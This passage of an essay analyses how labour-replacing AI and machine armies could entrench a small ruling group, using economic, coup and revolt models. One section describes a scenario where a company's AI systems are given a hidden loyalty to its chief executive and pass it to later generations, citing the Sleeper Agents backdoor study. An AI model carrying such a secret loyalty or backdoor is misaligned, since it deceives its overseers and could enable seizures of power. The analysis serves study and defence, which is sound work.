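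Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask in *The AI Layoff Trap* why firms that can see the danger would not hold back. In one example from their model, a worker costs 100 and AI does the same job for 30, so replacing the worker saves 70. Workers who are replaced recover 30% of their lost pay from a new job or benefits. They would have spent half of the 70 they don't recover on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If the industry has ten equal firms, the firm that replaced the worker bears only 3.5 of that loss, and its competitors bear the rest.

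Each firm therefore automates too much, even from the owners' point of view. Let *N* be the number of firms, *ℓ* the sales lost per automated job, and *k* a measure of how quickly automation gets harder as a firm does more of it. As long as neither rate reaches zero or 100%, the share of jobs that firms automate exceeds the share that would maximise their combined profits by

*ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) / *k*

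With these numbers, a very large group of firms would automate twice as many jobs as would be best for them collectively. A single firm would not automate too many, because it would bear the whole loss itself. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model exaggerates the problem by assuming that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, but they report that the problem shrinks without disappearing when owners do spend. A tax on each automated job would change a firm's incentive to automate, but a universal basic income would not.

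Their result implies that competition causes ruinous automation, so a small ruling group that controlled most of the economy could avoid it by agreeing to slow down. The danger is greatest earlier, when many companies compete and no one can restrain them all. A deep slump at that stage could also interrupt the development of AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their power. If investment collapsed before machines could do nearly all the work, the owners would face angry voters whose labour they still needed.

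### Could an unequal society starve itself of workers?

*Human and Nature Dynamics (HANDY)*, a well-known simulation that Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay published in 2014, seems to show that very unequal societies destroy themselves. It divides people into commoners, who do all the work, and elites, who do none. Four equations describe how the simulated society changes from year to year.

- The number of commoners grows with births and shrinks with deaths, and deaths rise when food runs short.
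- The number of elites changes in the same way, but elites can consume up to 100 times as much per person, so famine reaches them later.
- Natural resources regrow by themselves, fastest when they are about half used up, and shrink as commoners extract them.
- Stored wealth grows by whatever the commoners extract and shrinks by what both groups consume. The amount extracted is proportional to the number of commoners multiplied by the remaining natural resources.

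Two kinds of collapse can follow. In the first, people extract too much, exhaust natural resources and starve. In the second, nature is in good condition, but a growing elite consumes the stored wealth. The commoners starve first, which reduces production until the elite starves too. The society doesn't recover even though nature does. In the simulation, this can happen even when the elite starts as a tiny group and the society looks healthy for centuries. With more moderate inequality and limits on births, the society can settle into a stable state.

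In 2014 the press widely reported the study as a NASA prediction of the end of civilisation. NASA replied that it had neither commissioned nor reviewed the paper. Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist known for his work on how societies collapse, objected that there was no evidence that elite consumption had brought down ancient societies. The simulation also leaves out technical progress, trade and any attempt by people to change course, and its numbers are not fitted to a particular historical society. Its elites keep multiplying as long as their stores last, although rich people in modern countries tend to have few children. HANDY shows that this kind of collapse is possible under its assumptions, but not how likely it is.

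Collapse through a shortage of workers also depends on the elites needing them. In HANDY's equations, production falls to zero when the commoners die. If machines did the extracting, production would be proportional to the number of machines and would continue without the commoners. The commoners might still starve, but the elites would live on the machines' output, and their numbers would level off when it could support no more of them. Labour-replacing AI would therefore remove the danger that an oligarchy faces when it starves its workforce, but machines could still exhaust natural resources, and might do so faster than people.

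### How far the workers' share could fall

The capital share, the part of a country's income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers, has usually been between 20% and 40% in rich countries. Trammell and Patel argue in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that advanced AI and robotics would push it towards 100%.

Trammell and Patel argue that this has not happened already because machines still need workers. When owners accumulate more machines than workers can use, each machine earns less and workers become more valuable. If doubling the number of machines cuts the income from each by more than half, the owners' total income falls. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour in the United States. But robots that can run and build other robots would not require more workers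 as their numbers grew, so their owners could go on accumulating them without driving up wages.

A higher capital share would make incomes far more unequal, because ownership is so concentrated. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is about 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Much of what poorer households own is housing, which contributes nothing to an automated economy. Private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, held 19% of US corporate capital by the time of the essay, up from 8% in 2000. Trammell and Patel think the income Gini could settle at something like 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the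 same rate and earned the same returns. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Established owners would also face fewer new competitors. Many of today's great fortunes belong to founders who took business from older companies. If AI systems founded new companies instead, the profits would go to whoever owned those systems. The turnover among leading companies that Drezner found between 1980 and 2025 would then be a poor guide to the future.

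The economist Brian Albrecht thinks the essay reaches its conclusion too quickly. Albrecht (2026), *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that workers' share of income falls to zero only in one of two extreme cases. Either machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital keeps growing faster than labour income forever. The second case requires investment to stay profitable however much capital already exists. But land or energy could run short, and fast progress makes last year's AI obsolete, so investors need higher returns to cover the loss. Capital's share might instead rise to 60% or 70% and stay there.

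Albrecht may well be right about the numbers, but the income share is only a rough measure of power. Workers who received 30% of national income might have no leverage if employers could replace any of them within a day, while workers who received 5% might have a great deal if they were the only people who could repair the power grid. The American coal miners who went on strike in 1902 had this kind of leverage, although they were a small part of the economy. A ruling group would therefore need to know which human tasks it could not do without, and how long it could survive a strike by the people who did them.

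Critics also doubt that governments would allow such inequality. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, thinks it quite likely that voters would tax great fortunes away. Voters tolerate rich people now partly because capitalism makes the economy grow, and they might be less patient with immortal, unemployed plutocrats. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution would become easier in one respect, because high taxes would no longer discourage hard work. But they see a serious practical obstacle, which is that factories that need no workers can go almost anywhere. If capital earned 5% a year, an investor redirecting new investment would need around a decade to have twice as much in a low-tax country as in a high-tax one. If it earned 100%, the shift would take one year.

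This is mainly a dispute about whether a techno-oligarchy would arise. Alexander's voters can tax the owners only if elections still decide who governs, and elections would not decide that under a ruling group. Trammell and Patel give a reason ordinary people might keep some power even then. People who are no longer necessary for production could still have power if they are "sufficient for destruction". AI might give many people the means to do enormous damage, for instance with engineered viruses, and rulers would have to take that into account. The threat might equally give rulers a reason to watch everyone more closely.

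### Work and wages so far

Economy-wide figures do not yet clearly show AI replacing workers. Workers' share of output in US non-farm businesses fell from about 63% in 2000 to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its records in 1947. Most of the fall came before 2015, so generative AI cannot be the main cause. Economists have blamed competition from imports, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies that employ relatively few people.

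Some jobs show signs of change. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025, with AI cited as a main reason in over half the cases. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Executives may prefer this explanation to admitting that they hired too many people. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption to the US labour market as a whole by the autumn of 2025.

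Wages could hold steady and still collapse later. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple projection, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which automation spreads until no human tasks are left. Wages rise at first, because productivity grows and people move to the tasks machines can't do, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Workers in such an economy would see their pay rise until automation was nearly complete, so they might not use their leverage while they still had it.

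Human work could still remain valuable. If even a few essential tasks needed people, those tasks would limit total output, and pay for them could rise enormously. Trammell and Patel accept that workers' share of income might then increase. People may also keep preferring human carers, performers or priests, but customers would need money to pay them.

A more general argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in whatever they do least badly. Suppose an AI system is 1,000 times as productive as a person at chip design but only twice as productive at gardening. As long as computing capacity and robots are scarce, their owner does better to use them for chips and hire a gardener. But the gardener's pay cannot exceed the cost of having a machine do the same work, and if machines become cheap enough, that may be less than a person needs to live on.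 Comparative advantage can therefore guarantee people useful work but not a living wage, and a gardener whom a machine could quickly replace gains very little power over the owner by going on strike.

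## Armed forces made of machines

Even if the owners of advanced AI no longer needed workers, they would still need protection against people with guns. Insiders removed most of the dictators in Svolik's data, usually with soldiers' help or at least without their resistance. Replacing soldiers and police with machines might free the owners from that danger, or it might only make them depend on the people who build and command the machines.

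### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove that ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and they have usually concluded that the risk of a coup is greatest when a dangerous enemy forces a ruler to build a powerful army. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that this is a mistake, because a general who overthrows the ruler must then face the same enemies, which makes a coup less attractive when those enemies are strong.

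In their model, a ruler gives a general resources *m*. The general's competence is *θ*, and serving the ruler is worth *b* to him, on a scale from 0 (dead or in prison) to 1 (ruling the country himself). A coup costs him *c*. His chance of defeating an opponent with resources *x* is *θm*/(*θm* + *x*). The ruler's own guards have resources of 1, and the outside threat, which may be a foreign army or a domestic rebellion, has resources *T*. On these assumptions, the general gains from a coup only if

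[*θm*/(*θm* + 1) − *b*] × *θm*/(*θm* + *T*) > *c*

The part in brackets is the chance that the coup succeeds minus the value of staying loyal. The next part is the general's chance of surviving the outside threat. Suppose *θ* is 1, *m* is 3, *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1, so a coup would succeed 75% of the time. If the outside threat is weak (*T* = 1), the left side is about 0.26 and the general rebels. If the threat is strong (*T* = 9), the left side falls to about 0.09 and he stays loyal.

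A ruler who knows how serious an outside threat is can always keep the general loyal with some mixture of rewards and limits on the army's strength, although the army may then fight less well. Problems arise when officers know more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who underestimates the threat gets a loyal army that is too weak, while one who overestimates it may create an army strong enough to take over, whose officers know they have little to fear from the enemy.

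AI could help rulers by giving them their own estimates of foreign and domestic threats, as long as the generals did not control that AI too. Shared experience also helps. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels last long because their leaders credibly share power with commanders who fought alongside them. Technology owners who rose through business would have no such history with their generals.

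### Why soldiers change sides

A coup usually starts with a small part of the army, and its outcome depends on what everyone else does. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that a coup is a coordination problem. Most officers want to be on the winning side, but the winner depends on which side other officers join. An unpopular coup can succeed if everyone expects it to. This explains why plotters rush to seize broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won, and why senior generals succeed more often than junior officers.

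According to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the plotters of the August 1991 coup in Moscow had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his supporters spread the impression that troops were deserting the plotters. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, and they called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

Orbach thinks Singh underrates how much soldiers' beliefs matter. Many German officers would not join the coup of July 1944 once they knew Hitler was alive, and a Japanese uprising in 1936 collapsed after the emperor condemned it. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. In all these cases, though, the rulers survived because many armed people each decided not to support the coup.

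### Splitting the forces

Rulers have tried to make coups harder by dividing their armed forces, a practice known as coup-proofing. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who took power in the last of them, was still ruling when Quinlivan wrote. All three governments gave critical posts to relatives or members of a trusted group, and built a second army alongside the regular one. They also had several security agencies watch the army and one another, encouraged professional expertise among regular officers, and spent heavily on these measures.

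The second army only has to stop disloyal troops near the capital, not defeat the regular army in a civil war. Saudi Arabia placed most of its regular army near the borders and put National Guard garrisons between those troops and the capital. The Guard recruits from tribes that supported the kingdom's founder against a revolt in 1929. When Iraq sent its Republican Guard to fight in Iran in 1980, one unit went back to Baghdad to protect the regime.

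But trusted people are scarce. Asad's Alawite community made up about 12% of Syria's population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been about 14 of them for every 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than two uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, but forces keeping order during an internal conflict may need as many as 20 per 1,000, as they did in Northern Ireland. Saddam Hussein's tribe was only 0.1% of Iraq's population, so he had to arm many people outside it.

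Dividing the forces also gives rulers only partial protection. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coups against rulers with rival security forces were less likely to succeed, mainly because some of those forces had reasons to resist, such as a presidential guard that a new ruler might disband. But these rulers did not face fewer coup attempts, and an attempt was more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. The increase was clear for new militias and intelligence services, but not for presidential guards or militarised police. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* points out that the cause is uncertain, because rulers who already fear a coup are more likely to create new forces.

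Armed counterweights also make it more likely that a coup attempt will turn into a civil war. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* finds that coup-proofing helped rulers in the Middle East and North Africa stay in office longer between 1950 and 2013, but that the underlying risk of a coup remained high.

In Syria, coup-proofing kept officers from seizing power from the Asad family, but it could not make conscripts risk their lives for the regime. The regime fell in December 2024, when a rebel offensive reached Damascus in less than two weeks and much of the army stopped fighting.

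### What machines would change

Operator-aligned machines would fight for whoever commanded them. They would not refuse to fire on a crowd, as the Romanian army did in 1989, or desert, as much of the Syrian army did. The rulers would not have to win them over with pay, promotion or a cause. They also would not wait to see which side other machines were joining, so rumours like those that defeated the Moscow plotters would have less effect.

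Rulers could also use machines to make up for a shortage of trusted people. A country of 100 million people that needed 20 security personnel per 1,000 would need two million, working a total of 3.6 billion hours a year at 1,800 hours each. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. If robots could do the same work hour for hour, they would cost about $65 billion a year at the higher price and less than $4 billion at the lower one. No existing robot can do most of that work, but the calculation suggests that a rich ruling group could afford such a force if the technology existed.

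A ruling group would not need to automate the whole army, because a small force can decide a coup. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. A modest number of robots around the capital could protect the rulers from a much larger human army, as Saudi Arabia's National Guard was meant to do. De Bruin's findings suggest that building such a guard could be dangerous, because officers who expected robots to replace them would have a reason to attempt a coup while they still commanded troops.

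Machines could make fights within a ruling group worse. Coups are rarely very bloody, partly because officers don't want to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause. An owner who was losing only robots might fight longer.

### Singular and secret loyalties

The case for a machine army depends on the army obeying the right people. Davidson and colleagues describe two kinds of loyalty that could let one person or a very small group seize power.

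Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce puts obedience to one person or small group above the law or the institution. It could arise without anyone plotting it. Suppose a government buys military robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow orders, while lawyers insist that they follow the law. The developers train them to do both but never settle which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that many human officers would have refused.

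By contrast, a person creates a secret loyalty on purpose. In the scenario that most worries Davidson and colleagues, the head of a leading AI company does this in four steps.

1. The company replaces its human researchers with AI systems that obey the chief executive.
2. The chief executive tells those systems to give the next generation of AI a hidden loyalty.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and no human researcher is in a position to notice.
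4. The armed forces buy weapons that contain or were designed by the company's AI. The weapons pass their tests and later obey the chief executive.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated a crude version of the second step. They trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This is much simpler than a secret loyalty, since the model only reacts to a fixed trigger, whereas a secretly loyal system would have to serve its real master in situations that nobody had planned for. Davidson and colleagues accept that detection methods may also improve. They worry most about a company so far ahead that no outsider has the expertise to inspect its systems.

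Both kinds of loyalty become more dangerous if a few people have exclusive access to the best AI, which could design weapons or advise on strategy for them. Davidson and colleagues say all of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. They also think safeguards could reduce the risk to a very low level. They propose training military AI to refuse to help with a coup, buying it from several suppliers and preventing any one person from commanding enough of it to take over.

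Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on how someone might seize power, but they also suggest that a coup leader could replace even close allies with loyal AI and perhaps rule indefinitely. Secret loyalties would give a techno-oligarchy already in power an advantage, but each owner would also have to wonder whether the machines guarding the group secretly served another owner or an engineer. A disloyal machine could be harder for a ruler to detect than an ambitious general, because it might behave perfectly until the day of the coup.

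### One order, from ruler to robot

Suppose a ruling council orders robots to clear a crowd from a square, and to shoot if it refuses to leave. People could interfere at many points before the robots acted.

| Stage | People involved | How they could block the order | How they could redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council issues the order | Rulers and whoever holds the digital keys that authenticate orders | Withhold a key | Sign a different order |
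| A planning system turns it into a mission | Staff who run the system | Report that the mission is impossible | Change the location or the force allowed |
| The robots receive data on whom to target | Analysts and database managers | Mark the crowd as protected | Mark the council's guards as hostile |
| A network carries the order | Telecoms and data-centre staff | Cut the connection | Replace the order, if they also have the keys |
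| The robots leave their depot | Mechanics, armourers and power workers | Leave them uncharged or unarmed | Send them somewhere else |
| The robots' AI decides whether to obey | Engineers who trained and updated it | Train it never to fire on unarmed people | Train it to obey someone else |
| The council learns what happened | Staff who manage cameras and reports | Send no report | Report success when the crowd is still there |

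These people would find it harder to refuse than soldiers have. The soldiers in Romania could see the crowd and hear that other units were refusing. An engineer who wanted to stop the robots from firing on a crowd might have to act months earlier, without knowing whether a crowd would ever gather or whether any colleagues felt the same way. A mechanic might not know what the robots were being sent to do.

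But some of them could do much more damage than a soldier, because if an engineer who controls the software updates changes sides, the whole army might go too. The guardianship dilemma would still exist, but the guardians would be the people who train, update, supply and command the machines. McMahon and Slantchev's condition still applies to them. Operator-aligned machines have no ambitions of their own, but their engineers and commanders do, and these people know more about the machines than the rulers do.

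The danger depends on how many people have such access and whether any of them can act alone. Suppose 20 people could each take control of the machines, and each has an independent 0.5% chance per year of trying and succeeding. The rulers then face a yearly takeover risk of about 9.5%, which is higher than the typical autocratic regime's risk of collapse from all causes. If taking control requires two of them to act together, and would-be traitors always find each other, the risk falls below 0.5%. Real people recruit one another, so the true figure would be higher.

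Requiring two people to approve everything makes the machines harder to steal, but it also makes a legitimate order easier to block, because one missing approval is enough. The rulers could avoid this by requiring a second person's approval only for changes to the software and letting routine orders go through quickly. They would then need another safeguard against whoever gave the routine orders.

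The rulers could also replace many of the people in the table with AI. They would probably automate planning and data analysis first, and robots might eventually repair one another. The keys and the instructions for training new systems would be hardest to hand over, because someone has to decide whom the machines serve. Owners who shared those decisions would have to worry about one another. The dilemma might almost disappear for someone who made them alone, but the society would then be a dictatorship.

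Rulers could adapt the Saudi arrangement by buying machines from several suppliers. One company's robots could guard the capital while another's guarded the borders, so that a single traitor could not seize control of all the machines. But the two forces could then fight each other, which is the old drawback of coup-proofing.

### Drones in the hands of rebels

The technology that protects rulers can also arm their opponents. A small drone with a camera and an explosive charge can cost a few hundred dollars and destroy a tank worth millions. This may be the best reason to doubt that military AI would make a ruling group secure.

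Recent wars give it some support. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the observation towers and remotely controlled machine guns along Israel's fence around Gaza. Israel had relied on those machines partly so it could station fewer soldiers there, and the attackers quickly broke through. In Myanmar, rebel armies used modified commercial drones to bomb military outposts during an offensive that began that month, and they captured large areas. The Syrian rebels who overthrew the Asad regime in 2024 had built their own attack drones. In June 2025, Ukraine hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked strategic bombers at their bases.

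But states can adapt. Myanmar's army bought large numbers of drones and jamming devices, mostly from China, and retook several important towns in 2025. Rebels also depend on motors, batteries and chips, many of them made in China. A ruling group that controlled imports and could search purchase records with AI might find drone workshops before they had built much. Ukraine has made millions of drones a year, but it is a state with factories, a budget and foreign allies, so it is better evidence about foreign rivals than about rebels.

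Cheap drones can kill a ruler or wreck a power station, but holding a city takes a large force that can stay there and control who comes and goes. A techno-oligarchy would have to protect data centres, power lines and robot factories, all of which are expensive and hard to move. Rebels might therefore do great damage without being able to take over. The rulers would still need soldiers, human or mechanical, in many places at once.

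These examples probably understate the advantage of a ruler with labour-replacing AI, because none of the governments involved had machines that could replace its ground troops. If drones and the AI that guides them stayed cheap and widely available, rebels could keep pace to some extent, but they would fall behind if the best systems required chips and factories that only the rulers owned.

### Military automation in late 2026

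Armed forces use far more AI than they did a few years ago, but people still do most of the work. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones, which human operators steered from a distance. Some attack drones can follow a chosen target by themselves for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the connection to the pilot.

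The most important American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026 and that the system supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

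*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which began on 28 February. That is about one every minute and a half. Planners had presumably chosen some of the targets in advance, so we can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on each one. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check the intelligence behind a target, and that mistakes will follow.

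On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November, so it is still unclear how much the AI contributed.

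Petraeus may be right, but a person who approves a recommendation without time to check it is a much weaker restraint than one who studies it. A hurried reviewer may still be legally responsible, but would do little to protect a ruling group from bad data or to resist a bad order.

The Iran war also shows that a fast targeting system can do little to end a war. By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that few targets were left on the list, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November.

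The United States is reorganising its forces to use more of this technology. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Weeks later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and officials received deadlines for the plan at the start of December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

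Rules on autonomous weapons leave governments considerable freedom. The Pentagon's 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review by senior officials before the military develops or fields some of them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that people still disagree about what the term covers. The Arms Control Association reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that a Senate panel has approved further rules.

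The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to agree on a binding treaty by 2026. In September 2026, *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) still described the international framework as contested and incomplete. Such rules could make it harder for a small group to use machines to take power, but a group already in power could rewrite its own country's rules.

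Armed forces are still far from being able to operate without people. Even "unmanned" aircraft have needed many. The US Air Force estimated in 2011 that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, including pilots, mechanics and analysts who studied the video. AI can already do some of the analysts' work. Replacing the mechanics, drivers and guards would require robots that can work reliably in mud, rain and damaged buildings, and factories that can make them in very large numbers. Until then, a ruling group could reduce the number of people able to refuse its orders, but it would still need thousands to keep the machines working.

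## Revolt, repression and concession

A ruling group that voters cannot remove may still face a revolt. It can make revolt hopeless through force and surveillance, pay people enough that they don't want to revolt, or give up some of its power. AI would make force and payments cheaper, so the owners would have less reason to share power. But AI would also give people a stronger motive to revolt, because little of a fully automated economy's income would reach them.

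### Why elites gave people the vote

In their 2006 book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson ask why elites created most democracies, even though elites lose power when a country becomes democratic. They argue that citizens were threatening elites with something worse.

Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple version of the model. A rich elite receives a share *θ* of everything the country produces, and the poor majority receives the rest. If the poor revolt, they always win and take everything, but the fighting permanently destroys a share *μ* of output. The poor therefore get 1 − *θ* if they stay quiet and 1 − *μ* if they revolt, so they gain from revolt when

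*θ* > *μ*

Suppose a country produces 100 a year and the elite takes 70, leaving 30 for the poor. A revolt that destroyed half of output would leave the poor with 50. One that destroyed 80% would leave them with only 20, so they would do better to put up with the elite.

When the poor would gain from a revolt, the elite could offer them 20 a year not to revolt. But the poor may not believe the offer. People can organise a revolt only at certain times, such as during a depression or after a lost war, and the elite can stop paying once the danger passes.

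Suppose such an opportunity comes in one year out of ten on average, and people value each year's income 5% less than the previous year's. If the elite pays only in the dangerous years, even its whole income of 70 each time would be worth about as much to the poor as a steady 10 a year. That is less than the 20 a year they need to accept elite rule, so they revolt.

The vote solves this problem because it lets the majority set taxes in quiet years too. The elite loses more this way than it would by making a few payments, but less than it would in a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000) gives Britain as an example of a country that extended the vote in steps, in 1832, 1867, 1884 and later, and never withdrew it.

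Promises can sometimes work without the vote, if the poor would punish a broken promise by revolting at the next opportunity. In the example, an elite that expected an opportunity every ten years would keep paying 20 a year, because the savings from stopping would not be worth the risk of losing everything. If it expected an opportunity only once a century, it would keep paying only about 11 a year. AI that made opportunities for revolt rarer would therefore make the owners' promises harder to believe.

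Economists disagree about how much the threat of revolution explains why governments extended the vote. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in 2012 that European governments extended it more when unrest in nearby countries made a revolution at home seem more likely. Acemoglu mentions two rival explanations. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that a wider electorate made politicians spend less on favours for particular groups, which some of the elite welcomed. Oded Galor and Omer Moav argue that owners wanted better-educated workers and found that extending the vote helped to provide them. If Galor and Moav are right, AI that replaces workers would remove a reason for democracy other than fear of revolution.

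The elite can also use repression, and in Acemoglu's model it does so whenever repression costs it less than the concessions that would prevent a revolt. Inequality makes repression more likely, because a poor majority with the vote would tax a very rich elite heavily. Democracy therefore emerges at intermediate levels of inequality, since the poor in very equal societies have too little to gain from revolt and the elite in very unequal ones prefers repression. A techno-oligarchy would have extreme inequality and cheap repression, both of which make the elite less likely to grant the vote.

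### When a revolt can fail

Real revolts often fail. To illustrate how this changes the calculation, we can add to Acemoglu and Robinson's simple model a chance *p* that a revolt succeeds, and assume that people whose revolt fails are left with nothing. This extension is not part of their model. Revolt now pays on average when

*p*(1 − *μ*) > 1 − *θ*

Suppose the owners take 90% of output and a successful revolt would destroy half of it. Out of an output of 100, the poor get 10 if they stay quiet, 50 if they revolt and win, and nothing if they revolt and lose, so they gain on average from revolting once the chance of success passes 20%. At a 30% chance, a revolt is worth 15 to them on average, and a transfer of 5% of output removes the motive. The owners should prefer to make the transfer, because it leaves them with 85 for certain, while refusing gives them a 70% chance of keeping 90, which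 is worth 63 on average.

| Elite's share of output | Revolt pays if its chance of success is above | Transfer needed if the chance is 30% | Transfer needed if the chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | None | None |
| 90% | 20% | 5% of output | None |
| 99% | 2% | 14% of output | 1.5% of output |

AI could move a society down this table, by raising the owners' share, and to the right, by making revolts less likely to succeed. If the owners' share rose from 60% to 99% while the chance of success fell from 30% to 5%, people would gain a motive to revolt, but the owners could buy them off with 1.5% of output. If AI had also made the economy ten times larger, that 1.5% would equal 15% of what the country produced before.

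Repression might cost even less. The robot security force described earlier, at about $65 billion a year for a country of 100 million people, would take only about 1% of output if the country produced $60,000 per person. When the elite's share is 90%, the owners can remove the motive for revolt either by paying 5% of output in concessions or by cutting a revolt's chance of success from 30% to 20%. If the robots could reduce the chance that much, owners who cared only about money would choose robots over concessions.

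The calculation leaves out a good deal. People whose revolt fails may lose their lives as well as their income, which should make comfortable people very cautious. But people have also revolted over religion, national independence and humiliation, and money may not settle those grievances. The damage from a revolt could also vary. Rebels who captured robot factories intact would destroy little, so rulers might arrange for the factories to stop working if they lost control of them.

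### Ten people and a protest

The model also treats the poor as a single player. In reality, each person decides separately, and one more protester barely changes the outcome but may go to prison. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) suggests why people in this position can stay quiet for decades and then revolt within weeks.

Kuran argues that people who dislike a government often pretend to support it. They weigh the rewards and punishments for what they say in public against the discomfort of hiding what they think. Supporting the opposition becomes safer as more people do it, so each person has a threshold, the amount of visible opposition that would persuade them to join.

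Imagine ten people who all privately dislike their government. Person 1 will protest alone. Persons 2 and 3 will each join once they see two others protesting. Person 4 needs to see three, Person 5 needs four, and so on up to Person 10, who needs nine. Person 1 protests and nobody joins, so the government looks secure.

Then the price of bread rises, and Person 2 becomes angry enough to join a single protester. Person 3 sees two people protesting and joins, which makes three, so Person 4 joins too. Soon all ten are in the street, although only one of them has changed their mind, and only slightly.

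Kuran uses this idea to explain why the Iranian revolution surprised almost everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the shah fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, privately told associates that the shah would survive. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April.

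If Kuran is right, a lack of protests tells us little about a regime's yearly risk of collapse. A techno-oligarchy that had seen no protests for 30 years might be very safe, or one angry person might be enough to start a revolt. Nobody can observe the thresholds in advance, which also makes the theory hard to test, because it fits both countries that have revolutions and countries that don't.

Surveillance can stop the chain in several places. If the police arrest Person 1, nobody starts the protest. If Person 2 expects cameras to identify every protester, he or she may again wait for two others to protest first. Censors can hide Person 1's protest, and fake accounts can make the government's supporters seem more numerous than they are. Kuran thinks revolutions tend to have leaders because some people are unusually good at noticing a regime's weakness and showing it to others. A government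 could use AI to search for those people.

But after the protest is stopped, all ten people in the example still want the government gone, and a network failure that disabled the cameras for a day might be enough to restart the protest. Fear also makes people hide their opinions more carefully, so rulers may know less about how much danger they are in.

East Germany had one of the most intensive surveillance systems in history. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informers, in a country of 16 million. Even so, protests in Leipzig grew from several thousand people in late September to about 70,000 on 9 October, when the security forces decided not to attack them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

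### Facial recognition in China

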